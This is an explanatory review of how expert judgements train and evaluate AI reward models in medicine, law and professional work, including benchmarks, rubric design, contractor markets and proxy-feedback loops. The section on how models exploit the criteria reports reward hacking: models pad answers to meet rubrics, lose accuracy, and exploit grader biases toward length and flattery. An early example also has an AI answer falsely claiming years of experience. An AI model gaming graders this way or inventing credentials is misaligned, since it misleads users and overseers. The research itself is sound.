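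ProMedical compares two answers on safety violations first, then on accuracy and completeness if they tie, and then on bonus qualities such as empathy if they still tie. One test question came from a couple who had lost an earlier pregnancy and were anxious about a screening result. Both answers read the result correctly. The more comforting answer claimed "15+ years" of experience reviewing such reports, and lost because the claim was false. Geng and colleagues suspect that many raters would have preferred that answer because it sounded authoritative, but they did not test this.

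Existing reward models did poorly on the test. PairRM, a general model, picked the better answer 59.0% of the time and a small medical verifier 51.1%, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5 and 86.6% for the reward model that Geng and colleagues trained. Safety was the main weakness. PairRM was right on 79.4% of the comparisons on accuracy and completeness, but only 60.4% of those on safety. The safety figures are uncertain, because they rest on 230 comparisons and the paper reports the trained model's safety accuracy as 87.4% in one place and 77.4% in another.

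### HealthBench and its AI grader

HealthBench has become a common benchmark for medical answers. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. AI models generated some of the conversations, and people trying to expose models' weaknesses produced others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total.

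GPT-4.1 does the marking. OpenAI checked it against physicians and found that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, The Decoder reports. Other figures suggest that this is not a high standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians, nearly always two for each combination of answer and criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Agreement of 77.5% sounds good, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65%. Kappa is therefore only about:

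(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36

A grader could reach that level and still make many mistakes that a careful physician would avoid. Disagreement was most common on criteria about asking for more context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), and least common on those about hedging (19.2%).

*GAPS* (2025), a competing benchmark, objects that people chose HealthBench's criteria and weights by hand without explaining why one point mattered more than another. GAPS derives its rubrics from clinical guidelines and accounts for the strength of the evidence. This should make the criteria more consistent, since guidelines record what panels of experts concluded after reviewing the research. It helps less when guidelines conflict or don't cover the question.

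In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, which uses conversations that physicians wrote while working with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. The conversations cover advice on patient care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases, which should remove some of the ambiguity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access. By May, OpenAI's free model GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as the company's latest frontier models on a range of health tests, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

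Physicians' answers now score lower than a model's on criteria that physicians wrote. Physicians' judgements may therefore be more useful for training than answers they write for a model to imitate. A long rubric rewards thoroughness, and a busy physician may leave out points that a colleague would consider obvious, so the result doesn't show that the models diagnose better.

### Judging scans and finding wrong steps

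*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 AI models judge answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. Three general practitioners with four to five years of experience compared two AI answers to each question on accuracy, relevance and four other qualities. The best model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with them 68.9% of the time. Most models built for medicine agreed 54% to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

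The gold labels are also open to question. Ding and colleagues support their reliability by reporting that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample, but with only two options, at least two of three people must agree. They also report that all three agreed for most of the qualities, which is more informative, but they give no kappa. The images include eye scans and tissue samples, which ophthalmologists and pathologists train for years to read. A general practitioner is an expert on many of the questions people ask a chatbot but is much closer to a lay reader when looking at a retina. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the doctors.

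The task in *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is to find the wrong steps in a chain of medical reasoning, which is closer to proof grading. Language models inserted 14 kinds of error into sound reasoning, and 86 physicians checked the results. In one example, the reasoning includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis, a rare tumour. Physicians who independently marked the same 5,763 steps agreed on 84.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.69.

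GPT-5.4 scored highest among the general models, with 75.4% on a measure that averages success at spotting wrong steps and at recognising sound ones. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 86.6% after training on 6,870 questions from the same collection. When Zheng and colleagues trained the model without the physicians' corrections, the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 76.7% to 70.1%, and the share of fully correct chains it wrongly flagged rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. Physicians reviewed the test set in the same way, so part of the benefit may come from learning their conventions. Even so, this comparison is clearer evidence of the value of expert review than ClinAlign provides.

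The trained model was much better at detecting incorrect content than missing content. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites. Detecting a missing step requires knowing that it belonged there. The best judge trained on mathematics caught only 31.7% of the wrong steps, so skill at checking mathematics did not make up for a lack of medical knowledge.

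The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three AI models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 questions where the models did not. Some of the rejected corrections were probably mistakes, but others may have caught errors that only a physician could see, which is where expert labels would be most valuable.

### Why physicians agree more on errors than on priorities

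In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied medical decisions that depend on values. They used a language model to help write 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will, for safety, and discharging the patient, out of respect for autonomy. When 25 American physicians chose between the options, their agreement measured by kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes.

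| What physicians judged | Source | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer meets detailed criteria | Geng and colleagues | – | 0.88 (weighted) |
| Whether a reasoning step is wrong | Zheng and colleagues | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Which of two answers is better | Lyu and colleagues | about 70% | 0.47 |
| Whether an answer meets HealthBench criteria | *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
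| Which of two reasonable options to recommend | Chandak and colleagues | about 62% | 0.24 |

Whether a step is wrong is a narrow question that a physician can often settle by checking the patient's notes or a textbook. Choosing the better answer means weighing many such points at once. Two physicians might agree that one answer is more complete and the other gives the urgent advice sooner, yet prefer different answers because one physician cares more about completeness.

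Another exercise by Chandak and colleagues supports this explanation. Eight physicians marked whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect each of four values, such as autonomy and avoiding harm. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought the option affected the value and the other did not. They rarely disagreed about whether an option promoted or violated a value.

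The HealthBench figure shows that turning a judgement into a checklist doesn't guarantee agreement, because a criterion can still require the rater's judgement. For example, two physicians can read the same follow-up question and disagree on whether the answer sought enough context.

The range in the table probably exaggerates the difference between errors and priorities. Language models planted the errors in MedPRMBench, and planted errors are likely to be more clear-cut than natural ones. Chandak and colleagues chose their dilemmas because reasonable physicians could disagree about them. Most medical questions, like the ClinAlign pairs, fall between these two extremes.

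### No test against what happened to the patient

None of these studies checks a judge's verdicts against what later happened to a patient. Many of the people who asked the ClinAlign questions were presumably ill, but nobody found out what they had. Med-RewardBench uses real medical images, but its gold labels are the general practitioners' preferences. HealthBench's conversations are simulated, and the dilemmas about values have no correct answer.

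MedPRMBench comes closest, because one of its seven sources, MedCaseReasoning, draws on published case reports, in which doctors describe a real patient and the diagnosis they eventually reached. Most of the other sources are exam questions or questions about research papers. Even with the case reports, the judge only has to find a planted error, not decide which of two plausible diagnoses proved right.

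Without confirmed outcomes, these tests can't expose mistakes that physicians share. A better test would give the judge the notes from the first day and two candidate diagnoses, then score its choice against a biopsy or another definitive result. The test would need many cases, because a sensible first guess sometimes turns out wrong. It would also have to accept answers that rank several possibilities, since early notes often don't support a single diagnosis.

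### What a reward model should learn when physicians split

Some medical questions, such as whether a patient should have accepted six more months of gruelling treatment, can't be settled by a test the way a biopsy can settle a disputed diagnosis. The only gold label available for these questions is a divided vote.

The simplest approach is to train on the majority's choice, which was also the starting point for ClinAlign's rubrics, but this discards the size of the majority. If 25 physicians split 14 to 11 and the reward model learns from all their votes, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(14/11) = 0.24. If a developer replaces the votes with a single label for the winner, the model instead learns as large a gap as the training allows. Keeping the individual votes costs nothing extra once physicians have cast them.

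Even when the reward gap between two answers is accurate, the trained model can give one answer far more often than physicians prefer it. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of answer A over answer B by e^(gap/β). If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model gives A 56% of the time, which matches the physicians' split. If β is 0.1, the odds become (14/11)^10, or about 11 to 1, and the model gives A 92% of the time.

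Chandak and colleagues put each dilemma to 12 models ten times and found that models do tend to take one side. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. The study did not investigate the cause, so reward training is only one possible explanation. Four of the models also gave the patient's autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% among the physicians. Unusual priorities would affect far more people in a popular model than in a single physician, because the model would bring them to millions of conversations.

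Recommending each option at random, as often as physicians choose it, would be no better for patients. A good answer would explain both options, say that physicians differ and ask what matters most to the patient. A reward model can learn to favour such answers only if some appear in its training data, and they may be scarce. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, models still recommended one option in about 99% of responses, although their explanations usually mentioned values on both sides.

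This treatment would be wrong for many other splits. If one physician overlooked a drug interaction, the label needs correcting. If a cardiologist and a surgeon disagree about a heart drug, the cardiologist's vote should probably count for more. If the question left out the patient's age, the reward should go to an answer that asks for it. Votes alone don't distinguish these cases, so physicians would have to give reasons, at least for the pairs they disagree on. ClinAlign had about 3,150 such pairs. At two minutes per physician per pair, giving reasons would have taken another 315 hours and cost about $7,600, adding 50% to the original work.

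ProMedical avoids some of these arguments by deciding in advance that safety comes first. In training, an answer can earn at most 1 + β for quality, where β is a small allowance for bonus points, and each safety violation subtracts at least 1 + β. An otherwise perfect answer with one violation therefore scores at most zero. This is reasonable when the violation is a fatal dose, but much harder to defend when it is a missing referral to the emergency department, since HealthBench's physicians disagreed on about a quarter of their marks for emergency referrals.

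## Legal, financial and other professional work: paying experts to write grading criteria

Anyone can answer some legal questions by looking up a statute, but others, such as how to plead a weak defence, depend on a lawyer's sense of what will persuade a court. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models judge answers to both kinds. It contains 1,331 pairs of answers to questions on Chinese law, with tasks ranging from reciting an article of a statute to drafting an indictment.

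Every question came with a reference answer, which annotators with legal training turned into a rubric. About 30 AI models wrote competing answers. A fixed rule scored the recitations and the predicted prison sentences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored everything else against the rubrics. Huang and colleagues then picked pairs of answers with a clear gap in score, had five master's students in law check which answer was better, and kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic score. The checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept.

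One question concerns a company that hasn't paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. In both answers, the authority should send a written demand, add a daily surcharge and finally go to court. The winning answer includes the surcharge rate, 3% a day, capped at the original fine. The losing answer has a tidy numbered list of steps but omits the rate. A reader who didn't know that the law fixes a rate could easily prefer the losing answer.

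### How reward models did on legal questions

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge at 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 83.7%. Nine models trained specifically as reward models did worse. The best two got 78% and the other seven got between 63% and 71%, while guessing would get 50%. Huang and colleagues conclude that training on general preferences transfers poorly to law. But the nine were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. For seven of them, the test also included an ordinary chat model of the same family and size, and six of the seven beat it. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from size and general ability. Specialised legal training didn't help much, since LegalOne-8B, a model built for legal work, got 74.7%, slightly less than the general Qwen3-8B.

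The scores probably overstate how good the AI judges are, because Huang and colleagues discarded every pair on which a student disagreed with the automatic score. Those are the pairs where a lawyer might have caught an AI grader's mistake. For drafting tasks, the students also saw the grader's reasons, which may be why they agreed with one another on 96% of those pairs but on only 65% to 76% of the others. Their overall agreement was 79%, so a judge that scores 87% may be close to the limit of what these labels can measure.

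Giving the judges the reference answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. On questions that call for a decision, such as predicting a sentence, GPT-5.2 went from 78.9% to 93.9%. Some of this gain was inevitable because the annotators wrote their rubrics from the same reference answers. On drafting tasks, three of the five models tested improved and two got worse. A lawyer can argue a defence well in several ways, so a judge given only one reference pleading may mark down a good defence that uses a different argument.

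### Training a legal reward model without lawyers' preferences

Huang and colleagues then trained their own legal reward models. They took questions mostly from judicial exams, collected six answers to each, and had GPT-5.2 mark the answers out of ten against a reference answer. They paired the best and worst answers to each question, which produced about 39,000 training pairs without a lawyer comparing any answers.

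| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| No extra training, reference answer supplied | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Trained to output a score, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Trained to output a score, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Trained to write an assessment, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Trained to write an assessment, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

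The paper calls the gains limited and inconsistent, which is fair for Qwen3-8B. Its best trained version was still less accurate than the untrained model given the reference answers. But the older Qwen2.5-7B gained 7 points from training on only 6,000 pairs, more than it gained from being given the reference answers. This may be because it knew less law before training.

None of these models learned from lawyers' preferences, so the experiment can't show whether such preferences would have worked better. It does suggest that developers can manage without them when a statute or an examiner has settled the question, because a strong general model that can read the settled answer gets about nine in ten comparisons right. This still relies on legal expertise, but the expert writes the answer once instead of judging every pair. Drafting a contract or advising a client has no settled answer, so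 somebody has to decide what good work would contain.

### Criteria in place of an answer key

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* credits rubrics with extending reinforcement learning to tasks that have no checkable answer. Rubrics also stay useful for longer than preference labels, which compare two particular answers to a prompt. A model in training soon starts writing different answers, and the same rubric can be used to grade all of them.

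*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much expert time direct comparison can take. The OpenAI team collected tasks from 44 occupations, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation then compared the finished work without knowing who or what had produced it, and each comparison took more than an hour. The design called for three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three graders per attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work. For *ProfBench*, another test of professional tasks, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) instead had experts write criteria in advance, so an AI can do the grading and a run can cost as little as $12.

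These savings help explain why AI companies now buy so many criteria from experts. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, which quotes a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, describes one such project. Hundreds of people wrote prompts, then a chatbot's ideal reply to each, then a detailed checklist of what made the reply ideal.

### One task from prompt to review

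A finance task from ProfBench shows what the work involves:

1. An expert asks for an investment memo about the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which raises money for vaccines on capital markets. The memo should explain how the facility works, whether it has succeeded and which three to five other causes could copy it. The expert also explains how they came up with the prompt.
2. In projects like the one in The Verge, the expert would now write an ideal memo. ProfBench skips this step.
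3. The expert writes 15 to 60 criteria and gives each one a justification and a level of importance. One requires the memo to state that breaching the facility's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Another requires it to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective investments in health.
4. A reviewer with experience of writing such tasks recommends keeping or improving each criterion, and the two may go back and forth several times.
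5. The expert marks three AI models' memos against every criterion and briefly justifies each mark.

The criterion about liquidity took financial knowledge to write, but the one about vaccines rewards a sentence that a model could add to almost any memo on the subject. Even well-qualified people seem to find good criteria hard to write, since reviewers marked 41.4% of ProfBench's criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

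Each task took 10 to 20 hours. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives $35 to $150 an hour as the typical range of advertised pay. At those rates, the expert's time would cost $350 to $3,000 per task, or roughly $11 to $98 per criterion, excluding payments to reviewers and the recruiting company.

A reference answer can reduce the work of writing criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model drafts the rubric from the question and a reference answer, with instructions to treat the reference as a guide because it may not cover everything. Drafting works less well without a reference. When Huang and colleagues asked judges to write a rubric from the legal question alone and then apply it, most did about as well as before, but Kimi K2.5 fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers suspect that such rubrics stay generic, with criteria like clarity and completeness,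 when the case depends on a specific rule.

### How far experts and AI graders agree

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected criteria on a much larger scale at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion must test only one thing and contain everything the grader needs to know. The expert first places it on one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then gives it a weight from −10 to +10. A negative criterion might penalise an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant.

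A second group of experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, though accepting a colleague's criteria is easier than coming up with the same ones independently. Experts agreed much less about whether a given answer met the criteria.

| Study | What the raters judged | Experts with one another | AI grader with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | kappa 0.59 | kappa 0.60 (o4-mini) |
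| Wang and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | kappa 0.91 | kappa about 0.6 (estimate) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 71% raw agreement | 66% raw agreement |

Wang and colleagues scored ProfBench's graders by macro-F1, which averages how well a grader recognises the criteria an answer meets and those it misses, and subtracted a penalty for favouring particular models' answers. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2%. In PRBench, a macro-F1 of 80% corresponded to a kappa of 0.60, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa on ProfBench was probably close to that.

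If so, AI graders did about equally well in the two studies, and the difference was in how much the experts agreed with one another. In the study by Akyürek and colleagues, AI graders matched the experts because the experts often disagreed. ProfBench's experts agreed far more, perhaps because the reviewers had removed so much ambiguity, and the AI graders fell well short of them. ProfBench's criteria may also have been more clear-cut because it covers physics and chemistry as well as finance and consulting. These graders date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

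### How models exploit the criteria

An accurate grader can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model before and after training with a strong grader. Three leading AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without rubrics. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

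This is probably because rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on points to include and only 8.6% on whether claims were true or on things to avoid, so a model can earn most of the marks by mentioning everything that might be relevant. The rubrics were generated automatically, and careful experts might write better ones, but the physician-written criteria in HealthBench had a similar imbalance, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Experts can list what a good memo should mention far more easily than all the ways a memo can mislead.

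Graders also make recurring mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit that all three judges would have refused. In 36%, the answer met only part of a requirement with several parts. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer left unsaid, and in the rest it accepted a loose match, such as the right topic without the right claim. PRBench's rule that each criterion must test one thing should prevent many mistakes of the first kind. Graders may also favour answers that are long, flatter the user or claim to be high-quality, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

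Two recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model never trains on a fixed list. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on HealthBench Hard and 7% on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training. Both methods need little or no extra expert time, but neither guarantees that the finished rubric covers what an expert would care about.

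### When experts can't state their criteria

Rubrics depend on experts being able to say what they are looking for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested this with business proposals that AI systems had written from patents. Nine experts from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers asked the experts to describe their backgrounds, their criteria and their reasons for some example scores, then tried to get a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce each expert's scores.

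One method was model editing, which changes a small part of a model's weights to insert new information. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background details lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. When the reasons were added too, accuracy was also lower than with background alone for seven of the nine. Ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' actual scores sometimes worked much better, raising the share of exact matches for one expert from 9% to 46%.

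Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. This is plausible, but the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising. Model editing may also handle rules badly, since researchers developed it mainly to correct facts. An AI grader that reads a rubric as text works differently, so these results don't show that rubrics would fail.

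The experts' own scores also changed, though only slightly. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 37.5% had gone up by a point and 25% had gone down by a point. These shares are all multiples of one-eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

Accuracy also depended on the quality being scored. It averaged 36% for technical validity, which a reader can often judge from the proposal itself, but 6% for whether customers needed the product and 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a five- or ten-point scale would do better than 4%, so the model is probably part of the problem. But whether an idea is new also depends on what already exists, which the proposal alone doesn't show. A rubric for such a quality would have to supply the missing facts, and several experts' scores would be a better guide than one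 expert's checklist.

### The market for expert work

AI developers find many of these experts through intermediaries. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI in 2025, $10 billion for Mercor (a San Francisco company founded in 2023) and $2.2 billion for Turing. Another, Scale AI, claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available.

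Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star. That averages about $133 a day per contractor. The median advertised rate across 49 platforms was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs. At that rate, a contractor would earn $133 in less than three hours.

Pay varies widely, even for similar work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms that advertise roles in law, medicine and finance to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Jobs within this category may differ, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours a contractor gets.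 Fortune (2026) reports that some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

Vetting also varies. For *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing that pays $50 to $60 an hour, Mercor asks for a master's degree, finished or in progress, or a bachelor's degree with two or three years of experience. Applicants send a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a short paid assessment. Mercor may ask more of specialists. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and the experts they chose had 14 years of experience on average. A buyer of "expert" criteria could get work from people vetted to either standard and couldn't tell which from the label.

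### What can spoil the data

A feature in The Verge follows Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT and took a job training AI through Mercor. According to *You Could Be Next*, Steepworks' summary of the feature, she earned $45 an hour and didn't know which company's model she was improving, and her project disappeared after two days. Mercor warns applicants in its generalist listing that projects may end early.

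These conditions are hard on the workers and probably bad for the data. Two days leave little time to learn what a client wants, and ProfBench's experts needed repeated reviews even with 10 to 20 hours per task. Secrecy about the client can also hide who will use the model. In PRBench, 47% of the legal questions represent users without legal training, and the rest represent experts. A tenant facing eviction and the tenant's lawyer would need different answers, and those answers would need different grading criteria. A data company could solve this by describing the intended users without naming the client.

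Another risk is that contractors use AI to write the criteria. The buyer then pays an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself, containing mistakes its graders are likely to share. Wang and colleagues banned AI at every stage of writing and marking for this benchmark, though this is hard to enforce when people work from home. They cite DeepResearch Bench, an earlier test of long reports, as a warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both its criteria and its reference answers, then scored over 97% on them, far ahead of every other model.

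Some uses of AI are easier to defend. Huang and colleagues let their law students use a language model to understand a long question but not to analyse the candidate answers. This saves reading time and leaves the judgement to the students, although a faulty summary of the question could still lead a student to the wrong verdict.

### The case for and against buying expertise

Buying grading criteria from a data company is fast. A developer that needs tax lawyers from a particular country can hire them through the company without building its own network, and they can often start at once. The developer can also set minimum qualifications, reject vague criteria and pay for another review where experts disagree. An open prize or a volunteer project gives the developer less control over who takes part and what they work on.

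The main drawback for everyone else is that the results usually stay private. Fortune reports that Mercor's contractors help create the tasks and rubrics for its benchmark, APEX, which covers medicine, law, consulting and investment banking. Akyürek and colleagues class APEX as closed. Outsiders can't check private criteria for errors, and several developers may each pay a lawyer to write the same rule. The one good reason for secrecy is that a test stops being useful once models have trained on it. But developers could keep a test set private and still publish other criteria. Akyürek and colleagues released all 1,100 tasks in their paper and held back a separate set. Wang and colleagues planned to publish half of their tasks.

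The experts may also be helping to automate their own jobs. Advisor Perspectives calls AI training a clear example of work that AI has created. Contractors interviewed by Dzieza saw it less favourably, and one screenwriter called it "the gig economy to the very extreme", according to Longreads. Both descriptions could be accurate if the work pays well while a model is being trained in a profession and becomes scarce afterwards.

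Lawyers and analysts learn to judge work partly by doing it as juniors, and ProfBench's tasks are the kind its experts might have given a junior colleague. If models take over those assignments, developers will have fewer people with the experience to write the next set of criteria.

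## Making a small amount of expert feedback go further

Few people can judge a new proof or write good criteria for a tax memo, and reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than they have time to give. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) ask how few expert judgements are enough. They look at work that an expert can still judge well but that a model produces much faster than the expert can read it. They use the expert's time to teach and check a cheaper judge, which then scores nearly all of the outputs.

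### The training loop

The cheaper judge is a proxy reward model, a language model that tries to give the score the expert would have given. Training goes round a loop:

1. Train the language model against the proxy's scores.
2. Stop when the expert's scores for fresh outputs start to fall, which means that over-optimisation has begun.
3. Collect written feedback and scores from the expert on the model's current outputs.
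4. Use the feedback to update the proxy, and return to step 1.

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so it is important to stop in time. In one version of the loop, they checked for over-optimisation every 50 training steps, using 100 expert judgements each time.

They tried the loop on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and planned the best first experiment. In both tasks, the proxy started as a copy of the model being trained. A larger AI model stood in for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each output, then gave the output a score out of 100.

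To find the upper limit on improvement, the researchers trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of that gain each cheaper method recovered.

| How the proxy learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
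| Feedback added to its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the largest batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The main prompt-based method turned the feedback into a rubric. A strong model read ten graded outputs and wrote instructions for the proxy. For the stories, the researchers generated 20 such prompts in each round and kept the three whose scores followed the expert's most closely. The whole run used about 3,000 judgements, mostly to compare prompts and check for over-optimisation. Only the first round helped much. For the research plans, the 35% is no improvement, since the proxy recovered 39% with only the original grading instructions.

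Fine-tuning changed the proxy's weights to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The smallest run for the stories began with 3,000 graded outputs and added 1,500 in each later round. Much smaller first batches would probably have failed, because fine-tuning on a few examples made the proxy agree with the expert less. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in their random starting point varied noticeably, so the percentages are approximate.

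### Why written reasons beat bare scores

In another experiment on the stories, the proxy learned from the expert's scores alone. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, yet over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. Proxies that learned from critiques recovered about 80% of the gain with a fraction of the data. They did equally well when the researchers kept only the written feedback.

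A likely explanation is that many different reasons could lead to the same score. If a story gets 55 out of 100, the cause could be flat dialogue or an ending that contradicts the opening. A proxy given only scores might learn that weak stories tend to be short, and the language model would then learn to write long ones. A critique that points out the contradiction gives the proxy a specific flaw to check for in the next story. DeepSeek's meta-verification of proof analyses relies on the same idea.

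Part of the advantage may come from the chance to reason before deciding, though, since the other proxies wrote a critique first while the score-only proxy produced a number directly. Reasons also need to contain useful information, and the general annotators' explanations in HelpSteer2 did not improve a reward model.

### A stronger model in place of the human expert

The study's main limitation is that no human expert took part. Opus can write a long critique of every output without getting tired, in a form that another language model can easily imitate, but a human expert is likely to write only "the control group is wrong" and leave the proxy to work out why.

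The proxy may also have had less to learn from Opus than it would from a human expert. Haiku and Opus come from the same developer and were presumably trained on much of the same text, which might be why the untrained proxy did so well on research plans. If a human expert's judgement depends on experience that nobody has written down, the same number of examples could teach a proxy much less. Opus also supplied the final scores, so recovering 100% of the gain means that Opus scored the plans as highly as it did after direct training. It doesn't show whether an alignment researcher would prefer them.

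The comparisons between methods, such as critiques versus scores, seem most likely to carry over. The exact savings depend much more on who the expert is.

### Choosing which outputs the expert sees

Ye and Benton tested two ways to save expert time by picking the outputs expected to improve the proxy most, and neither raised the proxy's agreement with the expert more than random choice did. One picked outputs to which the proxy gave inconsistent scores when it graded them ten times. The other picked outputs on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. This gave the second method an advantage, because it used the expert's scores in advance.

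The test was narrow, since the researchers selected from about 100 outputs and only five to ten fit in a prompt. The prompt's wording mattered more than the choice of examples, since two prompts based on the same examples differed more than the selection methods did on average.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for language models trained directly on preferences. Selecting prompts on which the model was uncertain, and pairs of answers that it rated far apart, gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The selection method did prevent some training collapses in Gemma-2B, the least stable of the models. The study tried only this one method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges supplied the labels.

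The best evidence for selection comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). Its reward model had 100 slightly different scoring components. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm selected the pair whose predicted winner varied most between components to be judged. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, this approach matched a standard method that used 200,000. Some of that gain came from updating the language model and the reward model after every 64 judgements instead of collecting all the data first.

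One of the paper's examples shows the kind of uninformative comparison that selection can avoid. The model was asked for the sentiment of a comment and answered "Positive." in one attempt and "Positive sentiment." in another. The reward model would learn nothing from comparing these two answers, but it would learn from comparing "Positive." with "Neutral." However, the study simulated its rater with a larger reward model, whose choices varied at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula. This simulated rater had none of the blind spots that make lay raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer. The paper's projected thousandfold saving at a million judgements is an extrapolation.

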